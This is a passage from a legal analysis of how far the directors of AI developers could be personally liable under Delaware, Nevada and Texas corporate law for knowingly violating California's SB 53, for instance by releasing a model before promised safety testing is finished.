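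The allegation is weakest on harmful manipulation, because the framework calls OpenAI's approach to that risk "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The allegation is stronger on loss of control, because the framework says OpenAI currently estimates how likely and how severe that risk is, even though it calls most of the risk's tiers exploratory too. SB 53 requires the company to summarize such assessments when it releases a model. OpenAI's transparency reports may therefore be incomplete if it made the assessments and left them out, or it may have broken its framework if it never made them.

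No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's directors knew about the missing tiers before September. The Midas Project's accusation may since have alerted them to the problem, but the Qualcomm case suggests that receiving an accusation doesn't prove that a board accepts it. The directors' position would be much weaker if OpenAI's own lawyers agreed with the Midas Project and the board still left the tiers out of the next release.

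California has not taken a public position on either allegation. In February, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It later announced an investigation into incidents caused by OpenAI's models, including the Hugging Face attack (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's directors do not have to wait for the state to decide, because the company could publish the missing tiers or amend the framework before its next release.

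## What exculpation covers in Delaware, Nevada and Texas

The fifth premise of the argument against the directors is that exculpation does not cover bad faith or knowing violations of law. This is broadly true in Delaware, but Nevada and Texas define unprotected conduct more narrowly, so a developer's state of incorporation matters.

Most large frontier developers incorporated in Delaware. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public benefit. OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Alphabet and Meta were ordinary Delaware corporations at the start of 2026. Elon Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in 2023. In 2024 he moved SpaceX, which has since bought xAI, from Delaware to Texas. Votes by the SpaceX and xAI boards could therefore fall under different rules.

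### What a Delaware charter can excuse

Delaware's legislature passed section 102(b)(7) in 1986, during a crisis in the market for directors' insurance. It allows a charter to include a clause "eliminating or limiting the personal liability" of directors and, since 2022, of some officers. The text in Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* restricts such a clause in several ways:

- The clause is optional, so directors have this protection only if their company's charter includes it.
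- It covers only money damages. A shareholder could still ask a court to stop an early release.
- It covers only breaches of duty to the company or its shareholders. It doesn't affect a state's penalties, a lawsuit by someone a model has injured, or a claim under federal securities law.
- It doesn't apply to anything directors did before the clause took effect.

The statute then lists the conduct that a charter cannot excuse. The table applies that list to the board that voted to release a model before outside experts had finished the promised tests.

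| What the charter cannot excuse | Does the vote fit? |
|---|---|
| Any breach of the duty of loyalty | Yes, if lawbreaking for profit is disloyal, as Delaware judges have written |
| Acts or omissions not in good faith | Yes, for the same reason |
| Intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law | Yes, because the lawyer told the directors that the release would break SB 53 |
| Unlawful dividends and share purchases (directors only) | No |
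| A transaction that gave the person an improper personal benefit | Only if someone gained improperly, which the example does not suggest |
| Any claim by or on behalf of the company (officers only) | Yes, for an officer who took part |

This overlap matters because a judge might reject one of the labels. Bainbridge and Eisenberg doubt that directors who take nothing for themselves are disloyal. Even if a Delaware court agreed, the directors would still have committed a knowing violation of law, whoever they meant to benefit. In other cases the shareholder may need the bad-faith exception. Directors who stop an investigation to avoid learning of a reportable incident might not commit a "knowing" violation, but a court could still find bad faith.

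These exceptions only take away a defense, so the shareholder must still prove a breach and the harm it did.

Exculpation helps directors most at the start of a lawsuit. Since the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *In re Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2015), a shareholder who wants damages from protected directors has had to allege facts about each one separately that support a claim the charter cannot excuse. A director who voted against the early release could therefore get out of the case quickly, while those who voted for it would have to defend themselves.

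### Why officers have less protection

Delaware's Supreme Court held in 2009 that officers owe the same duties as directors, but charters could not exculpate officers until August 1, 2022. According to National Law Review's *Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Section 102(b)(7)*, an exculpation clause can now cover senior officers such as the president, chief executive and chief financial officer. It can't protect them when the company sues or when a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, which are the most likely suits over a violation of SB 53.

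Suppose the chief executive, without checking, tells the board that the outside experts have finished, when the experts still have two months of work left. The directors believe it and approve the release. Nobody has knowingly broken the law. If a court finds that both the directors and the chief executive were grossly negligent, the charter protects the directors from damages but not the chief executive. A chief executive who also sits on the board is protected only for what they did as a director.

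### When the company or an insurer pays

Directors without exculpation may still pay nothing themselves. Section 145 of Delaware's corporation statute governs indemnification, in which the company covers a person's legal costs or liabilities, and also allows the company to buy insurance. SB 53's penalty falls on the developer, so directors need coverage only for the cost of lawsuits against them.

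When an outsider sues a director, the company may pay the legal expenses and any settlement or judgment only if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or at least not opposed to, the company's best interests. Directors who knowingly broke the law would have trouble meeting the good-faith condition.

In a derivative suit, the company may pay a director's expenses, but Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that it has no power to pay the judgment. Otherwise the company would hand back the money the director had just paid it. If a court finds the director liable to the company, the company can't pay even the expenses unless a court approves.

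These limits take effect late in a case. Under section 145 of the Delaware Code, a company may pay directors' legal expenses during the case if they promise to repay the money if they are found not to be entitled to it. The company must reimburse the expenses of directors who succeed "on the merits or otherwise". It would therefore have to reimburse a director who voted to break the law but won because the shareholder missed a procedural requirement.

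A company may insure directors even against liabilities that it could not indemnify. If the company owns the insurer (a "captive"), the policy must exclude knowing violations of law, but the exclusion applies only after a final, non-appealable judgment in the underlying case has established the violation. Ordinary commercial policies usually have a similar exclusion.

Moon writes that suits over lawbreaking fall outside most directors' insurance. McDonald Carano's *Response to Michal Barzuza's Draft Article Nevada v. Delaware*, a 2026 defense of Nevada law by lawyers and academics, says insurance covers most settlements of governance suits in Delaware, citing the $190 million settlement with Meta's directors in 2025. Both can be right, because a settlement ends the case before a final judgment can trigger the insurance exclusion. Moon also accepts that directors rarely pay out of their own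 pockets, and thinks the threat to their reputations influences them more.

Suppose shareholders sue over the early release and the directors' defense costs $10 million. If the directors settle for $30 million, the company can pay the lawyers and the insurer can pay the settlement. If they go to trial and the court finds in a final judgment that they knowingly broke the law and owe $60 million, the insurer can refuse to pay and the company isn't allowed to pay the judgment for them. The company could also ask for its $10 million back. The directors therefore have a strong reason to settle, even if they think they would probably win.

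If a developer is based in California, its directors' insurance coverage could also depend on which state's law governs the insurance policy. California's insurance code bars insurers from covering a loss that the insured person caused by a willful act. The Delaware Supreme Court, however, held in *RSUI Indemnity v. Murdock* (2021) that Delaware's public policy does not prohibit insuring directors, even for fraud.

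### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must serve its shareholders, within the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit in its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* gives them two protections. Under section 365(b), a decision that involves this balancing satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under section 365(c), a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation or indemnification, unless the directors have a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

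Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors could try to use section 365(b) to defend a vote to break SB 53. They would say they weighed safety against profit, took legal advice, had no personal stake, and decided the public was better off with a careful company in the lead. Read literally, the section would then treat them as having satisfied their duties, so they wouldn't need exculpation.

*Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026) shows how strong this protection can be. Shareholders challenged a financing that would leave two investment funds with about 85% of MPower, a public benefit corporation. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the case in July 2026 because the shareholders had not alleged facts suggesting that the directors were uninformed. The court compared the "sound judgment" test to the law of waste. For a deal to count as waste, the company "would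 literally have to get nothing whatsoever" in return. A profitable early release would easily pass the "sound judgment" test.

But MPower's directors were choosing the terms of a lawful financing. A public benefit corporation is still subject to the rest of Delaware's corporation statute, which allows companies to form only for lawful business. The balancing requirement is best read as a rule about whose interests directors must weigh when they choose among lawful options. Section 365(c) does not help the directors in the example either, because it covers only a failure to balance and does not mention knowing violations of law, which section 102(b)(7) lists separately. The special rules therefore probably change nothing for them, though no Delaware court appears to have decided the question.

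The company's stated purpose might even be used as evidence against its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its mission. According to Anthropic's page on the trust, it can, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks, "rather than prioritizing being the first to market above all other objectives". A shareholder suing over a rushed release would quote that passage. Members of the public could not sue on that basis, however, because under section 365(b) directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

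### Nevada's automatic protection

Nevada protects both directors and officers without any clause in the charter, and a company that wants them to face greater liability has to write that into its articles. Under section 78.138 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, someone seeking damages from a director has to:

1. rebut the presumption that the director acted in good faith, on an informed basis and with a view to the company's interests
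2. prove that the director breached a fiduciary duty
3. prove that the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

Unlike Delaware, Nevada has no separate exceptions for disloyalty and bad faith. A disloyal act leads to damages only if it also meets the third requirement.

The leading federal decision on what "knowing" means under Nevada's law is *In re ZAGG Inc. Shareholder Derivative Action* (2016). Shareholders sued because the company hadn't disclosed that its chief executive had taken out a loan secured by shares in the company. They did not allege that the directors knew the loan had to be disclosed. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that a violation is knowing only if directors know that their conduct is wrong. The court reasoned that Nevada's protection would be "an empty gesture" if directors could be liable just for knowing what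 they were doing, because they nearly always know that, as when they sign a document after reading it.

In *Chur v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court took the same view. Nevada's insurance commissioner, acting as receiver for an insurance company, had accused the company's directors of gross negligence. The court held that gross negligence was not enough and that the commissioner had to show that each director "had knowledge that the alleged conduct was wrongful".

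The directors in the example had that knowledge, because their lawyer told them that the release would break SB 53. Believing that the release was morally right should not protect them, because "wrongful" must surely include "unlawful" in a test for a knowing violation of law. Otherwise, any director with strong enough convictions could ignore a statute.

The commissioner's case returned to the Nevada Supreme Court, which ruled in December 2025 that the commissioner could amend the complaint to allege knowing violations. Donahue (2025), in *Nevada Supreme Court Finds Knowing Violation of Regulations May Constitute Breach*, emphasizes the court's view that knowingly breaking an administrative regulation can count as a knowing violation of law. White (2025), in *State of Nevada Comm'r of Insurance v. Chur*, summarizes the decision more narrowly, as a ruling on when a plaintiff may amend a complaint.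 The court did not find that the directors had done anything wrong. Still, if a regulation counts as law for this purpose, a statute such as SB 53 should too, along with the frameworks it makes binding.

Shareholders may not find it much easier to prove knowledge in Delaware than in Nevada. According to McDonald Carano's response, the Tenth Circuit thought Delaware courts would probably have decided the ZAGG case the same way, because they did not infer knowledge of details merely from directors' signatures on securities filings. A year later, though, Glasscock relied partly on signed annual reports in the FXCM case, where the practice at issue was central to the business. A shareholder with weaker evidence might do equally badly in either state.

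### Whether Nevada is a haven for lawbreaking

Moon argues that Nevada has become a haven for corporate lawbreaking by eliminating the oversight duty, defining knowledge narrowly, and making it hard for shareholders to obtain the internal documents they would need. Moon's examples include Twitter's move from Delaware to Nevada in 2023, when it became X. Moon says the move keeps shareholders from holding the directors accountable for violations of data privacy law.

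The argument is strongest for boards that avoid finding out what their staff are doing. If a developer's directors never arrange to hear about safety testing and the staff violate the framework, a Delaware court might infer bad faith. In Nevada, the directors would probably argue that they could not have knowingly broken a law without knowing what the staff were doing, and Moon expects them to escape liability.

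Moon accepts that Nevada companies cannot opt out of liability for knowing violations of the law, such as a board's vote to break it. But Moon doubts that Nevada's courts would always impose that liability, and wonders whether they might excuse intentional lawbreaking that made money for the company. This could matter for the first of Nevada's three requirements, because the shareholder would have to rebut the presumption of good faith, and the board in the example was well informed and wanted to benefit the company. Delaware's courts have said that profit does not excuse lawbreaking, but Nevada's do not appear to have said so.

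Nevada's defenders have responded mostly to another critic, the University of Virginia law professor Michal Barzuza, whose earlier work Moon builds on. McDonald Carano's response, which the Nevada law professor Ben Edwards drafted, points out that the statute plainly makes directors liable for knowing violations, and that no Nevada court is known to have let directors "knowingly scoff at their duties". It argues that the 2025 *Chur* decision contradicts Barzuza's claim that Nevada protects directors who consciously disregard their duties. It also cites cases in which the Nevada Supreme Court upheld damages against directors for fraud and allowed a claim of self-dealing to proceed. It says Nevada chose a different policy, accepting less oversight through litigation in return for fewer low-value suits and clearer rules.

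Another scholar, Jens Dammann, argued in 2013 that Nevada's protection doesn't really go beyond what companies can adopt under the Model Business Corporation Act. The American Bar Association's corporate law committee wrote the Act as a template, and many states follow it. If Dammann is right, calling Nevada a haven exaggerates how unusual it is.

These replies show that Nevada directors can be liable, but they concern fraud and self-dealing, which usually hurt the company. They don't settle whether a Nevada court would hold directors liable for breaking the law to enrich the company. The statute's wording favors liability, because it lists knowing violations separately from fraud. That separate category would cover little if it required proof that directors enriched themselves. According to Donahue, the 2025 *Chur* decision did not require such proof. Moon's argument is therefore more convincing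 for directors who don't check for violations than for directors who vote to break the law.

As a remedy, Moon proposes that public enforcement agencies watch companies from such states more closely. If California's attorney general took that advice, California would be more likely to catch a company chartered in Nevada, but the company's directors would be less likely to have to pay.

### Texas's 2025 changes

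Texas already let a company's charter exculpate directors, with exceptions much like Delaware's for disloyalty, bad faith and knowing violations. In May 2025 it enacted Senate Bill 29, which gives directors and officers further protection. This protection applies automatically to companies with voting shares listed on a national stock exchange, and other Texas corporations can adopt it in their governing documents.

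The act presumes that directors and officers act in good faith, on an informed basis, to further the company's interests, and in obedience to the law and the company's governing documents. To win, a claimant must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an *ultra vires* act or a knowing violation of law. The claimant must also set out the facts in detail at the start of the case. A separate 2025 act, Senate Bill 2411, let Texas charters exculpate officers as well.

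Texas seems to have copied much of this from Nevada, but its presumption that directors obey the law could help a shareholder. In Nevada, the shareholder would have to argue that directors who wanted to make money for the company lacked good faith. In Texas, minutes that record the lawyer's warning and the vote would directly rebut that presumption, whatever the directors' motive.

If Greenfield is right that illegal acts are beyond a company's powers, a shareholder might argue that the reference to *ultra vires* acts covers any breach of SB 53, even one the directors didn't know about. A Texas judge would probably resist that reading, because it would make directors answerable for honest mistakes and leave little reason for the act to mention knowing violations.

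### One vote in three states

The table compares the early release with less deliberate versions of it. It assumes that the Delaware charter exculpates directors and officers as fully as the law allows, and that Senate Bill 29 covers the Texas company. "Protected" means protected from paying damages to the company.

| What happened | Delaware | Nevada | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors vote for the release after their lawyer says it is unlawful | Not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
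| Directors know of the promise and the unfinished tests, but get no legal warning | Not protected if a court infers that they knew the release was unlawful | Protected unless the shareholder proves they knew it was wrong | Protected unless the shareholder proves a knowing violation |
| Directors stop an inquiry to avoid learning of a violation | Not protected if this was bad faith | Unclear, unless it counts as intentional misconduct | Unclear, for the same reason |
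| Directors never set up any reporting on safety | Not protected if this was bad faith | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Directors carelessly overlook the promise | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The chief executive carelessly tells the board that the tests are finished | Not protected | Protected | Protected |

The recorded vote in the first row is the hardest conduct to excuse in all three states. The states differ more in how they treat directors who didn't want to know and officers who were careless. An executive worried about liability for an honest mistake therefore has more to gain from a Nevada or Texas charter than a board that has already decided to pay the fine does.

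Nevada's indemnification statute also lets a company cover what its directors agree to pay to settle a derivative suit, while Delaware's mentions only expenses. Nevada directors might therefore be able to settle at the company's cost even without insurance.

A Delaware developer could also reincorporate in another state before the vote. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule to Tripadvisor's decision to reincorporate in Nevada, because the company was not trying to escape an existing or threatened lawsuit. A board that reincorporated because it already planned to break SB 53 would have a harder time defending the move, and the move would also be evidence that the directors knew the plan was unlawful.

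## What shareholders could recover, and whether they could sue

Directors who lose the protection of exculpation may still pay nothing. To sue on the company's behalf, a shareholder must first overcome the board's usual authority to decide whether the company sues. The shareholder must also prove that the violation cost the company money, and both steps are harder when the penalty is small.

### Whether profits cancel the loss

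Suppose releasing a model a week early earned the company $38 million, as in the earlier example, and all of it was profit. The company then paid a $1 million penalty. A court would find a loss of $1 million if it looked only at the penalty, but if it also counted the profit, it would find that the directors left the company $37 million better off.

The main authority for ignoring the profit is *Roth v. Robertson*, the amusement park case that Seitz relied on in *Miller*. Wheeler (1909) ordered the manager to return all $800 paid to silence complaints about Sunday opening, without asking how much the Sunday trade had earned. The shareholder who sued had learned of the payment and apparently didn't object at the time, but Wheeler held that this didn't matter because the payment was "bad in morals".

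*Roth* applies better to hush money than to a penalty, because the manager in that case spent the company's money on something illegal, while a developer that pays a penalty is following a court order. The closest equivalent to *Roth* would be a developer that paid an employee to keep quiet about a skipped test.

Lawyers often cite *Abrams v. Allen* alongside *Roth*. In *Abrams*, shareholders of Remington Rand accused its directors of dismantling factories to punish the company's workers. Desmond (1947) wrote for a 4–3 majority of New York's highest court that directors can be liable for using company property to do something unlawful, and the court sent the case to trial. But the shareholders had alleged that the closures caused the company "great loss", so the court didn't have to decide what happens when breaking the law is profitable. The directors later won at trial, where the shareholders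 argued only that the directors had been careless.

Lower courts in New York did face that question, and several required a net loss. In 1962 one of them dismissed a suit over a $50,000 antitrust fine because the shareholder had not alleged that the violation did the company any harm apart from the fine. If a court applied the rule that strictly, a $1 million penalty under SB 53 might not count as damage.

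Uebler wants Delaware to adopt a milder version. The shareholder would have to prove that the directors acted illegally and that this caused the company a loss. The directors could then reduce or eliminate the award by proving what the company gained from the violation, though they would still have acted in bad faith. Without such a rule, Uebler argues, shareholders would keep the profits and also collect damages from the people who earned them.

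The objection to counting the company's gains is that doing so protects directors most when breaking the law is most profitable. A board that expects a violation to earn $38 million and bring a $1 million penalty would know in advance that it could owe the company nothing. Ignoring the gains would give the company a windfall, but it would also give directors a reason to obey the law.

The American Law Institute's *Principles* take a middle position. Directors may subtract gains from the loss only if both came from the same transaction. They have to prove the gains, and a court can refuse to subtract them if that would be contrary to public policy. The directors in the example would therefore have to argue in open court that skipping a safety test was profitable. They could count only a small part of the $2 billion a year that the model brings in, because the company would have earned nearly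 all of it by releasing the model a week later. They also could not use the profit from one early release to offset the loss from another.

Delaware's courts don't appear to have chosen among these approaches. Uebler cites a 1993 case over the sale of Technicolor, in which the state's Supreme Court suggested that shareholders might have a claim even if they were paid more than their shares were worth. But a derivative suit is mainly meant to compensate the company, and a company that is $37 million richer has little loss to recover. A Delaware judge would probably count the gains in some form, unless persuaded that doing so would defeat the purpose of SB 53.

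### When the losses grow

The dispute over gains matters less as the company's losses rise. The table adds other costs to the $1 million penalty, on the assumption that the shareholder can prove the violation caused them.

| Cost to the company, besides the penalty | Total loss | Award if gains don't count | Award if the $38 million counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
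| $10 million for lawyers and investigators | $11 million | $11 million | Nothing |
| A court order to surrender the $38 million profit | $39 million | $39 million | $1 million |
| A $50 million settlement with investors | $51 million | $51 million | $13 million |
| $1 billion in damages to victims of a disaster | $1.001 billion | $1.001 billion | $963 million |

After a disaster, the shareholder would find causation hardest to prove. If the skipped last week of testing would have found nothing, the company would have released the same model a week later, and the disaster might have happened anyway. The shareholder would need evidence that the test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would then have fixed it or held the model back.

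Few directors could pay $963 million, and the limits on indemnification and insurance would affect how much the company could collect. Pollman cites research that found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which a public company's outside directors, who are not its employees, paid anything themselves.

A fall in the company's value is harder to recover as damages. In the earlier example of a 1% fall in a developer's shares, the $5 billion paper loss belongs to the shareholders. The company itself would lose money only if the fall had further effects, such as customers leaving or the company having to sell new shares at a lower price. Part of the fall would also reflect the fines and settlements investors expected, which the shareholder could not claim twice.

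Earlier gains also affect how much shareholders could recover. Microsoft's shares fell by nearly 5% in the week and a half after a federal judge ruled against it in an antitrust case in November 1999. Under the net-loss rule, as Uebler describes it, shareholders who had benefited while the same business strategy pushed the price up could not recover that loss from the directors.

### The board's control over the lawsuit

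A shareholder with a good claim for damages may still be barred from bringing it. Under the demand rule, the shareholder must ask the board to sue or show why asking would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court has explained that courts do not lightly excuse shareholders from asking, because derivative suits take power away from the board (quoted in Reed Smith, 2021).

The court set out its current test that year, in a case against Facebook's directors. According to a note by the law firm Shearman, they had approved a change to the company's shares, allegedly for the benefit of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Facebook abandoned the change but still had to pay litigation and settlement costs. The test asks three questions about each director:

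- Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
- Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability?
- Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half of the board, the shareholder need not ask.

The shareholder lost that case, partly because Facebook's charter shielded the directors from liability for carelessness. A charter could not protect directors who voted for an early release after their lawyer called it unlawful. They might face a substantial likelihood of liability, in which case a shareholder could sue without first asking the board to bring the claim. But if the company made far more than it lost, the directors could reply that they would probably owe nothing under the net-loss rule and could therefore judge the claim fairly.

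The test usually applies to the directors in office when the shareholder sues, not those who cast the vote. A board that had replaced most of its members since the early release could insist on deciding for itself whether the company should sue.

Even when the court excuses demand, the board can appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate the claim and ask the court to dismiss it. In the 1970s, shareholders of General Telephone & Electronics sued over more than $11 million in bribes and kickbacks, which at least four directors had known about. Three newly appointed directors concluded that the suit was not in the company's interest, and New York's highest court dismissed it in 1979. Delaware's courts make the company prove that such a committee was independent and investigated properly, and they may then decide for themselves whether to dismiss the suit. A committee looking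 into the early release could still make a strong case for dismissal, since the suit might cost more than the $1 million the company could hope to recover.

### Finding the evidence and owning enough shares

Shareholders usually need internal documents to make a convincing case that directors knew about a violation. Delaware lets them inspect a company's records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing for which they have some evidence. In the past, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails, especially where directors did business informally.

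In March 2025, Delaware limited shareholders' right to inspect company records mostly to formal records, including board minutes and the materials directors received when making a decision. To get anything more, a shareholder generally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

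The change would not much help a board that recorded its vote and its lawyer's warning, because shareholders can still inspect the minutes. The company could try to withhold the legal advice as privileged, but in 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court let Walmart shareholders see privileged documents about suspected bribery because they had shown good cause. The change helps directors much more if they agreed to the early release by text message and the minutes record only that they discussed the launch.

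In Nevada, shareholders have no general right to inspect board minutes. They need 15% of the shares to inspect the company's financial records, and that right doesn't apply to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. Nevada sets no minimum holding for a derivative suit, but a shareholder without documents would struggle to allege what the directors knew.

Texas gives shareholders more access to minutes, which they can inspect if they have held shares for six months or own 5% of the company. But its 2025 act generally bars them from inspecting emails and text messages, and it lets a listed company set a minimum holding of up to 3% of its shares for bringing a derivative suit. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion. Several large investors could combine their holdings to reach the minimum, but most would have little reason to join a suit over a $1 million penalty.

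To sue directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for failing to balance profit against the public interest, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed and that is less. This threshold should not apply to a claim that directors knowingly broke the law, because that claim is not about balancing.

To bring a derivative suit, shareholders must also have owned shares when the directors committed the wrong, and they must generally keep them until the case ends, as in the Massey case. People who buy shares when a developer goes public therefore can't sue this way over a vote its board took the month before. The earlier shareholders could, but in a private company they are mostly founders, investment funds, business partners and employees, many of whom would have approved of the early release. Some private companies also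 have employees sign away inspection rights in return for shares, and employees who hold only unexercised stock options are not yet shareholders.

### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

The litigation over Facebook's privacy violations is the best example of what shareholders can achieve when the penalty is very large. Facebook had agreed to a 2012 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order on user data. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users without their consent. The FTC found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

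Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors of letting the company break the order. They also alleged that the board had agreed to an excessive settlement with the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The D&O Diary's *Court Denies Dismissal Motion in Facebook User Data Privacy Derivative Suit* (2023) reports that in May 2023 Laster excused the shareholders from asking the board to sue, because many directors had close personal ties to Zuckerberg and might not have been willing to confront him. A founder's control over a company can therefore make it easier for shareholders to sue. Roth had benefited from the same principle, since the board of the amusement company consisted of the manager, his brother and their uncle.

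The Facebook shareholders' lawyers obtained more than 1.7 million documents and questioned 27 witnesses under oath, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and the two sides settled the next day, before Zuckerberg had to testify. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) calls the trial the first of any case with Caremark claims.

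The shareholders had sought at least $7 billion for Meta. They settled for $190 million, which the insurers will pay (Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026)). That is less than 4% of the FTC penalty, and about what Meta took in as revenue every eight hours or so in 2025. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement, which would leave the company $133 million. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, eight years after the first shareholder sued.

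Because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith or whether Facebook's advertising profits should reduce the damages. The directors had an obvious argument for counting the profits, since Laster described the company as trading user data for advertising money. But to fully offset the $5 billion penalty, they would have had to trace an equally large profit to the violations.

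Shareholders could recover much less from a $1 million penalty. If they recovered all of it and the court allowed a 30% fee, their lawyers would receive $300,000, far less than a case on that scale would cost. Shareholders would also find it hard to allege that the board had overpaid for a single violation to protect its founder, because the law limits what the company can pay.

A low cap per violation can still produce a large total if there are enough violations. In 2019 the FTC could seek only about $42,500 per violation, but Facebook had so many users that the potential number of violations was huge. Matching Facebook's $5 billion penalty would take 5,000 violations at California's maximum, or 1,668 under New York's caps. One early release would fall far short of that unless a court counted each user or each day as a separate violation, and even at one violation a day, reaching $5 billion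 in California would take more than 13 years.

A capped penalty could lead to a larger case. The state's investigation might reveal documents shareholders could not have obtained themselves, and a finding that the company had violated its framework would help them prove that the directors' plan was illegal. But the suit would be worth bringing only if the company had also suffered another large loss, such as a settlement with investors.

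### Court orders, removal and reforms

A shareholder who learns of the plan in time could ask for an injunction, and neither exculpation nor the company's expected profit should affect that request. Two New York cases from 1938 show how this differs from a claim for damages. A shareholder named Runcie sued two banks for buying insurance against dishonest employees from Lloyd's of London, although state law required a domestic insurer. One bank was still buying this insurance, and the court did not accept the lower price as an excuse. The other had stopped, and the court allowed it to argue that it owed no damages because it had saved money.

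Shareholders seldom hear about a secret vote before the company acts on it. An injunction would be more useful against a continuing violation, such as selling the model without ever finishing the promised tests.

Shareholders may be able to recover insiders' personal profits even if the company lost nothing. In *Diamond v. Oreamuno* (1969), New York's highest court let shareholders sue two executives who had sold their shares before the public learned of a 75% fall in the company's earnings. Delaware also allows such claims. In the Facebook case, Laster let one against Zuckerberg go ahead but dismissed similar claims against seven other directors. If an AI company's chief executive sold shares while hiding the board's decision to skip a safety test, a shareholder could try to make the executive hand over the profit from the sale, but could not use this claim against directors who sold nothing.

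Shareholders can also vote directors out, but not if the founder holds most of the votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta. Delaware's Court of Chancery can remove a director for disloyalty only if an earlier judgment has established the disloyalty, and a settlement like Meta's doesn't produce one. The court must also find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to prevent irreparable harm to the company.

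Governance reforms are easier to obtain because directors can agree to them without admitting fault. As part of the Facebook settlement, the board changed its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The FTC had already required more in 2019, including a board privacy committee and 20 years of outside oversight.

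Shareholders of an AI developer could ask for a board committee on model safety, or a rule that no model goes on sale until someone outside management confirms that the company has finished the tests its framework promises. A committee alone might change little, as happened at Massey. The rule would be more useful, because directors who wanted another early release would have to override a named person's written objection, and shareholders could inspect the record of that decision under Delaware's narrowed inspection right.
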